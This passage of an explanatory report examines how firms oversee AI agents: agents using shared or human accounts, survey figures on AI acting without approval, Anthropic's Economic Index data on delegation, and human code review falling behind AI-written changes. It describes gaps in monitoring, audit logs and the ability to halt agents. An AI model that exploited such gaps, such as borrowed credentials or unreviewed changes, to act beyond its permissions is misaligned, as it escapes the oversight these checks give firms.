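The log should separate the agent's actions from a person's. Suppose the agent uses the clerk's account, and 4,000 customer records are copied from the database under that account at 3 a.m. The log can't show whether the clerk, the agent, or a thief with the clerk's password copied them. If the agent has its own account, the shop can at least tell its activity from the clerk's, and can record which customer's question led to each lookup.

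IDC also recommends that agents inherit the permissions of the person using them, because an agent with broad access of its own could, for example, show the payroll to a warehouse worker. A firm can follow this advice and still give agents separate accounts, as long as each agent opens only what both it and the person asking are allowed to see. However, one of the teams Pan and colleagues studied found this kind of matching hard to enforce.

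### How often agents borrow an account

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, ran in January 2026. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' identities and access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

In the survey, 52 percent of organisations said their agents typically act under an application or workload identity, meaning an account that belongs to a piece of software. Shared service accounts were named by 43 percent, a separate identity for the agent by 36 percent, and a human user's identity by 31 percent. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because many organisations use more than one method. The survey counted organisations, not agents, so it can't establish the claim in the report's heading that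 most agents borrow an identity.

An agent that borrows an account also gets that account's access. About half of the respondents (52 percent) said agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system. Only 18 percent said an agent's access typically depends on its own permissions, while 23 percent said it depends on those of the person making the request.

In the survey's most quoted result on logs, 68 percent of organisations did not say they could "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Baron writes that these organisations cannot clearly distinguish the two, which overstates the result. The survey also found that 69 percent agreed they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever started them, although only 25 percent agreed strongly.

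Short-lived credentials were uncommon. Twenty percent of respondents said agents' credentials were refreshed continuously or at each use, 9 percent said rarely or never, and 33 percent did not know. Respondents who could estimate the engineering time needed to set up and maintain a typical agent's login most often said one to three days, followed by four to ten days. A developer can avoid most of that work by reusing a service account that already works.

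Credentials can also keep working after a firm stops using the agent they were made for. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that firms had paused, dropped or abandoned 31 percent of their agent pilots, and that many of these left working credentials behind. It gives no figure for "many", and Cequence sells protection for agents and their connections. But the problem is plausible, especially with shared accounts, because nobody can delete the delivery agent's login if the newsletter depends on it.

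### Who decides

The team that makes these choices varies from firm to firm. In Baron's survey, the main owner of agents' access was security at 28 percent of organisations, development or engineering at 21 percent, IT at 19 percent, and identity and access specialists at only 9 percent. Another 9 percent had no clear owner. At the shop, the head of customer service might ask for the agent, a developer might connect it using whatever account is available, and the person responsible for security might find out months later.

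The survey's respondents were just as divided over who is responsible after an agent does something unintended. Twenty-eight percent named security or IT teams, 25 percent named developers and 18 percent named the business or product owner, while 15 percent did not know. IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026) reports similar uncertainty in Deloitte's newer survey of 3,500 business leaders, which found that at 23 percent of organisations it was unclear who answers for a bad outcome.

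Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for containing security breaches, argues in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that the business leader who approved an agent should be responsible for what it does. The head of security, he says, should decide what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it. The advantage is that the person who gains from the agent also bears the blame for it. But this works only if the head of security can refuse access that the business leader wants.

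Nandakumara also explains that firms put off writing lists of permitted actions because it is hard to know in advance what a new agent will need, and nobody wants to break a workflow that has just become useful. Firms plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". In a survey published in October 2026, Illumio asked 1,100 IT and security decision-makers to name their two main controls for AI. About a quarter chose lists of permitted actions, which came last. Human oversight, containment from outside, and instructions and constraints built into the AI all ranked near the top.

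That ranking suggests that many firms see lists as secondary, even though most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Some of the three quarters of firms that left lists out may still have one but rely more on two other controls.

A list of approved connections also needs someone to maintain it. Many agents connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. In Cequence's survey, 14 percent of organisations let agents connect this way without restriction. Most of the others kept a list of approved connections, but only 49 percent of those with a list had a dedicated team that regularly maintained and audited it. Without that upkeep, new agents may still be able to use connections that were approved for earlier ones.

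### How far agents have spread

McKinsey's annual survey is the best available measure of adoption, partly because it defines agents fairly strictly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) counts only systems built on foundation models, such as large language models, that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Between 4 May and 8 June 2026, 1,719 people at all levels answered the survey. Among those at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among those at smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent.

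Respondents judged for themselves whether their firm was "scaling", and scaling in one department was enough to count. No more than 12 percent of all respondents reported scaling in any single function, such as IT or marketing. McKinsey also advises companies on adopting AI. Still, the rise among large firms is too big to be sampling noise alone, since the margin of error on this year's 40 percent is about 4 points.

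Agents are already connected to systems where a mistake could do harm. In Baron's survey, 56 percent of organisations had agents that interact with internal applications or the interfaces between them, 44 percent had agents in cloud infrastructure, and 35 percent had them in the pipelines that build and release software. Highly privileged access seems much less common. Check Point's *Cloud Security, 2026* (2026) reports that 64 percent of organisations had agents in pilot or production, but only 12 percent had agents with privileged access to core systems. Check Point sells cloud security, so it has no obvious reason to understate that last figure.

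### How much AI does without approval

Estimates of how many firms let AI act without approval vary widely. The highest, 70 percent, comes from Illumio, which asked whether AI now acts on its own in cases that needed a person's approval a year earlier. In August and September 2026, the polling firm Vanson Bourne interviewed 3,600 business decision-makers for Avanade, a technology consultancy. All worked at companies with revenue above $500 million, and more than half said their teams' AI acts without routine review.

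Avanade's figure combines two answers. According to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, it counts both AI that can "act within defined rules without routine review" and AI that finishes whole processes without approval. For generative AI, the total was 54 percent. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* reports that 19 percent said it completes defined processes without routine approval, which leaves about 35 percent for AI that acts within rules. The shop's refund agent would fit that last description if it paid refunds up to a firm limit of €50 without routine review.

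Other surveys covered approval in different ways. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders about agents' authority over important decisions. A second Cloud Security Alliance survey, from April 2026, covered how organisations divide work between agents and people. Token Security, which sells identity security for agents, commissioned it. Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations* covers only AI that helps security staff respond to attacks, which Darktrace sells. BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags* reports a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff. ISACA offers training and certificates but not software for controlling agents, so its poll is the closest of these to independent.

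| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumio, reported by Help Net Security | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | AI now takes actions that needed approval a year ago | 70% |
| Avanade, reported by Help Net Security | 3,600 business decision-makers | Generative AI acts within rules without routine review, or finishes processes without approval | 54% |
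| EY | 1,754 business and government leaders | Agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| Deloitte, reported by IO+ | 3,500 business leaders | AI decides or acts without approval to some or a moderate extent | 40% |
| Token Security, run by the Cloud Security Alliance | Organisations that use agents | Agents are fully autonomous | 13% |
| Darktrace | Security professionals | AI can act independently in security operations | 14% |
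| ISACA, reported by BriefGlance | Over 3,400 IT audit and security professionals | Most AI-generated actions require human approval | 36% |

The survey results differ mostly because the questions are worded differently. In the Token Security survey, 53 percent of firms let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier actions, while another 24 percent kept a person in the loop for most tasks. A firm in the first group could truthfully tell Avanade that its AI acts without routine review, and tell another pollster that people approve what agents do.

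### Why the interviews look so different

Pan and colleagues found that the agents they studied mostly ran for ten steps or fewer and followed fixed workflows. In some surveys, half of all firms let AI act alone, but these surveys and studies like Pan's often measured different things, so the findings may not conflict.

Several surveys include much older technology under "AI." Avanade asked about five categories, including predictive analytics and robotic process automation (software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and entries). For each of these two, 56 percent of respondents said the tools act without routine review, slightly more than for generative AI. Firms have run payroll scripts and fraud filters for decades without approving each action, so the rate for these older tools is weak evidence about AI agents.

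The figures also depend on whether a survey counts agents or organisations. Pan and colleagues asked builders about one agent at a time, while Illumio asked about the whole organisation. Suppose a firm uses AI for 20 kinds of action, and each kind has a 5 percent chance of having lost its approval step in the past year. If the losses are independent, about 64 percent of firms like this will have dropped at least one approval step (1 − 0.95²⁰), although 95 percent of the approval steps are still in place.

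Managers' survey answers also reflect what they believe about their firms' use of AI. In Darktrace's survey, 18 percent of executives thought their organisation gave AI a high degree of autonomy, compared with 14 percent of all respondents. Snyk's *The End of Human Speed Security* found that 50 percent of security leaders said AI was already acting without direct human review, but it describes some of this as "perceived". Snyk sells software security tools, and its own usage data show that a smaller but still significant group has formally deployed such systems. Builders know more about their own agents, but they may not know what the rest of the firm is doing.

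Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* summarises a September 2026 survey by OneTrust, which sells software for AI governance. Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organisations encouraged agents with oversight and controls in place, and 40 percent said their organisations encouraged them while controls were still developing. OneTrust has an interest in making firms look exposed, which need not make its numbers false but can affect which questions it asks and how it presents the answers. For example, it can emphasise the 40 percent, although the larger group already had controls, at least on paper.

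Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders in August and September 2025 for its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). Only 21 percent of their companies had a mature model for governing autonomous agents, and Deloitte concluded that agents were spreading faster than the controls on them. But only 23 percent of the companies used agents even moderately, so many had little to govern. The companies with mature governance may not have been the ones using agents, so the two figures don't show how far agent use had outpaced governance.

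Some of the difference may also be real. Pan and colleagues finished collecting answers in November 2025, and most of these surveys took place months later, after better models had come out and more large firms had begun scaling agents. Only Illumio asked directly about change, and a majority of its respondents reported that AI had gained authority. But their answers rely on memory of what needed approval a year earlier, and they don't show whether a spending cap, an automated check or nothing replaced the missing approval.

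### What survives these doubts

The most reliable findings come from surveys in which the same people answered a broad question and a narrow one, because an unrepresentative sample can't explain the gap between their answers. In Illumio's survey, 84 percent said they could see how AI accesses data and systems, but only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. In Cequence's survey, 94 percent of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only 33 percent limited agents to that minimum, and 34 percent checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it tried to act.

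It is also harder to answer yes to a narrow question. A firm that can audit 95 percent of its agents' actions would have to answer no if asked about every action. But the gaps still show that a manager's general confidence is poor evidence of control. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that 72 percent of respondents who were "very confident" they could prevent AI from accessing data without permission had experienced such an incident in the past year. The survey covered 750 leaders, and its sponsor, AvePoint, sells data governance software.

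Confidence about access also varies with the question. While 94 percent of Cequence's respondents trusted their own agents' permissions, 74 percent of Baron's agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. People can agree with the second statement without admitting a fault in their own agents, because it is about agents in general. Confidence about visibility varies in the same way. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* reports that only 23 percent of more than 1,600 leaders claimed "full" visibility into their agents, compared with Illumio's 84 percent. Rubrik, the data security company behind the survey of leaders, thought even 23 percent was probably too high.

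The finding that agents often use shared or human accounts is also fairly credible, because it concerns a concrete technical choice and the respondents worked in IT and security, where people can look up the answer. The exact percentages are doubtful because Aembit has an interest in the result and the sample was small. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 6 points. But the true percentages would have to be far lower than reported for the use of shared or human accounts to be rare.

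Answers of "don't know" are also useful evidence, because respondents gain little by claiming ignorance. A third of Baron's respondents did not know how often agents' credentials changed, and 56 percent of ISACA's did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident. Some of them may not be responsible for it. Yet 65 percent of organisations told EY they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. EY asked senior leaders, while ISACA asked the kind of staff who would have to carry out an order to halt a system or audit it afterwards.

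EY's results also offer some support for the idea that firms with better controls delegate more. Only 6 percent of organisations, or about 105, could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of their agents. Of these, 54 percent trusted agents to act on financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33 percent of the rest. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that firms will replace approval with other controls. EY notes that this is only a correlation, and leaders who are generally optimistic about AI may have answered both questions favourably.

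No government statistics office or academic group seems to have asked a representative sample of firms which accounts their agents use or what those accounts can access. The nearest academic evidence is Wu and colleagues' finding that few developers kept or audited records of their agents' actions. Illumio's 49 percent referred to firms that could audit every action, which requires keeping a log but doesn't require anyone to read it.

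## Do firms use AI to help people or to take over their tasks?

An agent can help an employee with a task or do the task in the employee's place. Anthropic has tracked both kinds of use since February 2025 in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Most editions sort a large sample of records into augmentation (working on a task with Claude) and automation (handing the task to Claude).

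The Index draws on people with individual accounts, who talk to Claude in the chat app about work, studies or personal matters, and on firms and developers that use the API. The chat figures leave out firms on Team and Enterprise plans, so most of the evidence about firms comes from the API data, which Anthropic added to the Index in September 2025.

### Five kinds of conversation

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) introduced the categories in the first edition, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* They had Claude assign each conversation to one of five patterns.

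| Pattern | Counts as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | A user asks Claude to put technical documentation into a standard format |
| Feedback loop | Automation | A user asks Claude to fix an error in a script, then comes back with the next error |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | A user drafts a marketing strategy with Claude, then asks for concrete metrics |
| Learning | Augmentation | A user asks how neural networks work |
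| Validation | Augmentation | A user asks Claude to check a database query that the user wrote |

In the validation pattern, Claude checks the person's work, but none of the five patterns covers a person checking Claude's work. That checking often happens outside the conversation, so Handa and colleagues could not see whether users checked an answer against other sources, rewrote it or pasted it straight into a document. They note that some conversations counted as automation may be augmentation, because the user edited the result afterwards. A user may also discuss a draft with Claude for an hour, which looks like augmentation, and then send it without reading the final version.

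The boundary between feedback loops and task iteration is unclear. In the first edition, nearly all feedback loops came from coding, where users passed error messages back to Claude. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is a user who asks for an edit to an email and then asks for a more casual version. That second request resembles asking for metrics in a marketing strategy, which the first edition counted as augmentation.

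### A roughly even split in chat

| Edition | Period of the data | Augmentation in chat | Automation in chat | Automation on the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 | 57% | 43% | Not included |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | 52% | 45% | About 75% |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | Slightly higher | No figure in the main text | Sharply lower |

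Some rows don't add up to 100 because some conversations fit neither category. In September 2025, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that automation had overtaken augmentation in chat for the first time. The share of directive conversations had risen from 27 to 39 percent in about eight months. The researchers suggested this was because the models had improved, people had learned to trust them with whole tasks, or different people were now using Claude.

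But Anthropic had also changed the model that sorted the conversations. When Appel and colleagues sorted the August data with the previous model, the automation share was 45 percent instead of 49 percent. If about 4 percent of conversations again fitted neither category, augmentation would still have been ahead, at about 51 percent. Directive use rose with either model, so the growth in delegation seems real, but automation's lead may have come from the change of model.

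The next change, a fall in automation, is just as hard to interpret. In its *Economic primitives* report, Anthropic (2026) found that automation in chat fell by 4 percentage points between August and November 2025. It suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory, had led people to collaborate more with Claude. But Anthropic had also changed the model it used to sort conversations. It says such changes usually have modest effects, but the August comparison showed an effect of 4 points, as large as the fall itself.

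The chat figures also depend on who uses the app and where they live. Only 46 percent of chat conversations in November concerned work. By February 2026, coursework had fallen from 19 to 12 percent of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with low adoption handed over whole tasks more often, even after adjusting for the kinds of task. According to Anthropic, Microsoft has found that people in lower-income countries use AI more for school, so growth in those countries could change the split even if firms used AI the same way as before.

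The AI Observatory, an independent project, has examined how Anthropic selects conversations for its studies. *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), a newsletter, reports that the project combined seven existing datasets containing 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 people who had consented to their use. Anthropic's filter for work-related conversations would remove 48 percent of these conversations, especially personal and sensitive ones. Removing personal use makes sense in a study of work, but the filter can still keep conversations that don't come from work at firms. Anthropic matches conversations to tasks from a US government list of occupations, so a dieter's question about nutrition can count as a dietitian's task.

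More experienced users also seem to delegate less in chat but more in Claude Code. In its *Learning curves* report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated more with Claude and delegated less than newer users. In Claude Code, experienced users turn on auto-approve more often. This may be because they hand over whole tasks in Claude Code and keep chat for work they want to talk through. Anthropic acknowledges that people who stay for six months may also have been different from the start.

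### Why the API looks more automated

Much API use is automated. Between November 2025 and February 2026, two kinds of work at least doubled their share of API use. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was financial trading, such as monitoring markets and proposing investments. A firm can run either without anyone typing a request.

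But Anthropic's method probably makes API use look more automated than it is, because each record in the sample is a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. Suppose a clerk at the kitchenware shop revises a reply to a customer over five exchanges, using a writing assistant the shop built on the API. If the clerk did this in the chat app, Claude would classify the whole conversation as augmentation. In the API sample, Claude might be given only the last exchange, a request for a shorter version, and classify it as directive.

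In its March 2026 results, Anthropic reports that augmentation rose slightly on the API while automation "decreased sharply". Both can be true only if many more records than before fitted neither category. Claude Code, which breaks a coding job into many small requests, had also grown to a large share of the API sample. The fall in automation may therefore reflect a different mix of records, so it is weak evidence that firms were taking tasks back from AI.

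### How automation can rise when nobody changes their habits

The overall automation rate can rise just because more use moves to the API. Suppose 50 percent of chat use and 77 percent of API use is automated. If the API accounts for 20 percent of all use, the overall rate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 77 = 55.4 percent. If the API's share grows to 50 percent, the overall rate rises to 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 77 = 63.5 percent, even though the rates for chat and API use haven't changed. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in the mix of groups.

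The overall rate can rise even while both groups automate less. If automation falls to 47 percent in chat and 74 percent on the API while the API's share grows from 20 to 50 percent, the overall rate rises from 55.4 to 60.5 percent. An observer would conclude that people were delegating more from the total alone, but less from the two separate rates.

Even so, the composition effect can reflect a real change in a firm's work. A firm might move its invoice processing from an employee using the chat app to software that calls the API. The employee no longer does that task, though the averages for chat and the API may hardly change. But API use can also grow because firms give AI work that nobody did before, such as researching every possible customer instead of the most promising twenty. The overall rate rises in both cases, but AI takes over someone's task only in the first.

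When work moves from chat to the API, both can also look less automated. Suppose each handles 100 sessions, and 50 of the chat sessions and 77 of the API sessions are automated. Twenty of the chat sessions are for coding, and 12 of those are automated. If the coding sessions move to the API unchanged, chat has 38 automated sessions out of 80 (47.5 percent) and the API has 89 out of 120 (74.2 percent). Both rates have fallen, but the total is still 127 automated sessions out of 200.

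Coding moved from chat to the API between August 2025 and February 2026, so a similar effect may have contributed to the March results. This would require coding to be more automated than the rest of chat but less automated than the rest of the API. However, Anthropic describes the coding that left chat as augmentative, and losing it would have made chat look more automated, not less.

The Index also can't give an overall rate for Claude, because Anthropic draws a million records from each group regardless of how much each is used. The records aren't comparable either, since a chat conversation with 13 exchanges counts once, while a coding agent may make dozens of API requests to finish one job. The API's share of use would therefore depend on whether an analyst counted requests, completed jobs, computing time or money spent.

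### How much Claude decides for itself

The January 2026 edition added a separate measure of autonomy, scored from 1 to 5, for how much decision-making a user leaves to Claude. In Anthropic's example, a request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automation because the user hands over the whole task, but its autonomy is low because Claude has little to decide. Planning a marketing campaign over ten exchanges could involve less automation and more autonomy. In the November data, chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average than API users, although API use was far more automated.

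In June 2026, Anthropic used this scale to compare Claude Code with chat and Cowork, its agent for general office work. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of the gap came from people handing over more of the work on the same kinds of task, and the rest came from differences in what they made. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output shown.

The difference is clearest for blog posts and articles. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had only one prompt from a person. The requests were otherwise similar.

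A more capable model explains only part of the gap in autonomy. Claude Code sessions used Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of models, 54 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for chat and Cowork conversations. But among sessions that used Sonnet, a less capable class, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher on autonomy. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

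If the product itself affects how much people delegate, a firm that moves its staff from a chat window to an agent may increase delegation without deciding to. But someone who already wants to hand over a whole article may choose Claude Code for that reason, while someone who wants to discuss every paragraph may prefer chat. To separate the two effects, Anthropic could assign people to one product or the other and give them the same tasks. Fewer prompts also don't always mean more delegation, since one prompt may contain a two-page brief with most of the decisions that another user would make over 13 rounds.

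People stay more involved in better-paid kinds of work, even though AI also produces more in each turn. Anthropic matched chat and Cowork conversations to occupations and compared the best-paid third with the lowest-paid third. In the best-paid third, Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

The June edition's main text gives no new overall split between augmentation and automation. In mid-November, Anthropic's page for the Index still listed 26 June 2026 as its last update, so it is unclear whether automation through the API had continued to fall.

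OpenAI's data suggests that delegation kept growing in the first half of 2026. In Johnston and colleagues' study, the share of Codex users who asked for work that would take a person a full day rose sharply. But the study measured the size of requests rather than who made the decisions, so its results can't be added to Anthropic's series.

### Tasks, jobs and hiring

Taking over a task is different from taking over a job. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to the interviewees, layoffs were rare, but companies were hiring fewer people. AI often paid off most where a company had reorganised its roles and workplaces to suit it.

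HeadTopics' Japanese summary, *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, adds that of 100 pieces of in-house software the companies had built with AI, 80 automated manual work and 20 replaced existing software. Employees had lost jobs because of automation at only two of the 58 companies, but about two thirds of the companies had cut hiring because of AI, and ten had increased it. The companies valued AI more for increasing output or improving service than for cutting costs.

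So these companies were using AI to take over many tasks while mostly keeping the people who had done them. When a firm hires fewer people, the effect on jobs is easier to miss because nobody loses an existing job. The sample is small and made up of Anthropic's own customers, and firms may prefer to describe job cuts as something else. The interviews are therefore better evidence that firms can automate tasks without layoffs than of how many do.

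Automation and augmentation can combine in the same job, as they did at one law firm. After the firm began using AI to write first drafts of some documents, junior lawyers had fewer chances to learn by drafting. The firm responded by adding a step in which junior and senior lawyers edited the AI's drafts together.

People who delegate more tend to be more optimistic about their work. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. Those with more automated sessions were more likely to expect AI to improve their pay, job security and prospects of finding a new job, and to say it had increased the market value of their skills. They may have been more enthusiastic about AI to begin with. People whose employer replaced them with software are also unlikely to appear in a survey of regular Claude users.

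### The laboratories' own work

AI developers have gone further than most firms in giving work to agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026, the interactive agents that employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person had also risen, with more code written, more sales closed and more contracts processed.

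Anthropic's employees still had plenty of work. Agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people will increasingly work on controlling AI. But the change also affected hiring, as it did at the companies in the interviews, and junior technical positions fell from 27 to 9 percent of the total.

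In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. The index uses automation levels from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at either AL3, where AI collaborates with people, or AL4, where it leads a task from start to finish under supervision.

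The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is so large that some real change is likely, but its size depends on where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls. If a researcher who used to correct an agent twice during an experiment now corrects it once, a rater might move the whole experiment from "collaborates" to "leads", even though the researcher's role has changed only a little. Anthropic also acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Outside researchers could test the result by rating a sample of the same work without knowing which month it came from.

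Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. This figure leaves out failed tasks, so it overstates how often an agent could be left alone. For example, if agents failed 50 tasks for every 100 they completed successfully, fewer than 50 of those 150 tasks, or less than a third, would have succeeded without help.

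The two laboratories' figures are compatible, because an agent can lead a task under supervision and still need someone to correct it. The figures are weaker evidence about ordinary firms, partly because much of the laboratories' work is software that they can test before anyone uses it.

### Why automation is not the same as losing control

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* presented the January edition as evidence that people were still overseeing AI. But the 52 percent augmentation share measured how people interacted with Claude, not whether anyone checked the result. It included people who asked Claude to explain something, in which case there may have been no work to oversee.

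Four ways of answering a refund request at the kitchenware shop show how little the categories reveal about control.

| What happens at the shop | How the Index would probably count it | Can a person stop a wrong refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Software asks Claude for a decision and holds it until a clerk has opened the order | Automation | Yes |
| Software asks Claude for a decision and pays at once | Automation | No, although the €50 cap limits the loss |
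| A clerk discusses the case with Claude over six exchanges, then opens the order before paying | Augmentation | Yes |
| A clerk discusses the case with Claude over six exchanges but never opens the order | Augmentation | In principle, but the clerk may miss the mistake |

The first two rows could produce identical API records. The last row would look collaborative, although the clerk may have spent all six exchanges on the tone of the reply. If the shop moved from the last row to the first, it would both increase automation and tighten control.

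Anthropic's other data also suggests that automation and human involvement often go together. About three quarters of API records counted as automation in November 2025, and Anthropic's separate study of tool calls found some human involvement in 73 percent of API calls. The samples differ, but the findings are compatible because a person can set up a task, hand it over and check the output.

By Claude's own assessment, it succeeded in 49 percent of API records in November, compared with 67 percent of chat conversations. Few firms could safely act on every result if half were wrong, so many of them probably test, retry or review the output. But some API records may look like failures only because they show one exchange from the middle of a job.

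To learn whether automation has weakened control, a firm would have to link each API request to its own records of what happened next. For refunds, the shop could check how often clerks opened the order before payment, how often they changed Claude's decision and how many wrong payments were made. It could then compare the figures from before and after it automated the task.

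## Can people still check the work that agents produce?

A firm that no longer approves each action an agent takes can still check the finished work. A coding agent's work usually ends in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Before the change becomes part of the product, another developer can read it (code review) and software can test it. Someone also decides when to release it to customers. In other kinds of work, the check may be a manager's signature on a report or the kitchenware shop's Friday review of twenty refunds.

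A reviewer who spots a mistake in a pull request can stop it before it reaches any customer, whereas the Friday review comes after the payment. As approval prompts disappear, firms depend more on both kinds of check. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already checked an agent's results and rarely watched it work.

Software organisations disagree about whether people should check agents' work at all. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes both extremes. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code. Debian, which develops a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every pull request.

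### One company doubles its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured progress by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into the shared code per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the results using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

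The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably caused only part of this rise. He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with their coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI use had raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so even that estimate may partly reflect their enthusiasm rather than the tools' effect.

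Suppose a reviewer has 10 hours a week and receives 20 changes, which allows 30 minutes for each. At 2.09 times the volume, the reviewer receives about 42 changes and has about 14 minutes for each. The median change at this company also grew from 35 lines to 61. If every change had the median length, the reviewer's time per line would fall from 51 seconds to 14. Alternatively, the reviewer could keep spending 30 minutes on each of 20 changes and approve the other 22 without reading them.

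The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold because it had more developers and each produced more. The number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by having AI review more of the changes.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
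| Human approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of changes on which a human reviewer wrote something rose by about two thirds, while the number without any human review rose about ninefold. Both estimates assume that the shares and the volume start from the same baseline. The share of changes without human review grew from 11 to 32 percent, while the total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its starting level.

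The number of changes that the median reviewer approved without comment also roughly doubled, while the number they commented on stayed at about three a month. As with permission prompts, an approval alone doesn't show whether the reviewer read the change. A reviewer who did read it may have had nothing to add, because the change was good or because an AI reviewer had already caught the small errors.

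Changes that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This is elapsed time, which includes evenings and time in a queue, so it doesn't show that reviewers spent longer reading them. The AI-authored changes also received about 9 percent more human comments, which suggests that reviewers were not just approving them without scrutiny.

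Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth originally took at least 63 hours from first commit (saved change) to completion. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Typical delays across the whole company improved sooner because more changes went through without a written human comment. He et al. conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human reviewers, who had not become faster.

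### What a low revert rate can miss

The extra code did not cause an obvious jump in failures. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91 to 85 percent. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. A company that had begun merging large amounts of broken code would probably have had to undo more of it, so the smaller share suggests there was no sudden breakdown.

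Neither the merge rate nor the revert rate captures much of the damage that takes longer to appear. The merge rate measures how many changes reviewers accept, so it becomes less informative once they are more lenient. A change is reverted only if someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. For example, the security flaws that Baumann and colleagues' scanner found in agents' code could remain in a working product for months without causing a revert.

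At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, developers opened an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. In a partial check, they found that developers who had just merged an AI-authored change were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) within a week. The likelihood of adding a feature rose by about as much, which suggests these developers were busier in general. The check misses fixes by colleagues and any defect that took longer than two weeks to appear.

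He and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company was unusually favourable to AI. It did not cap spending on AI tools, encouraged experiments and had many new repositories. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, while the estimate for older ones was 12 percent and could have been due to chance. A firm with mostly old code may therefore put less extra work on its reviewers. But it may also have fewer automated tests for when reviewers fall behind, so it could face more risk even if its output rises less.

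### Review at other organisations

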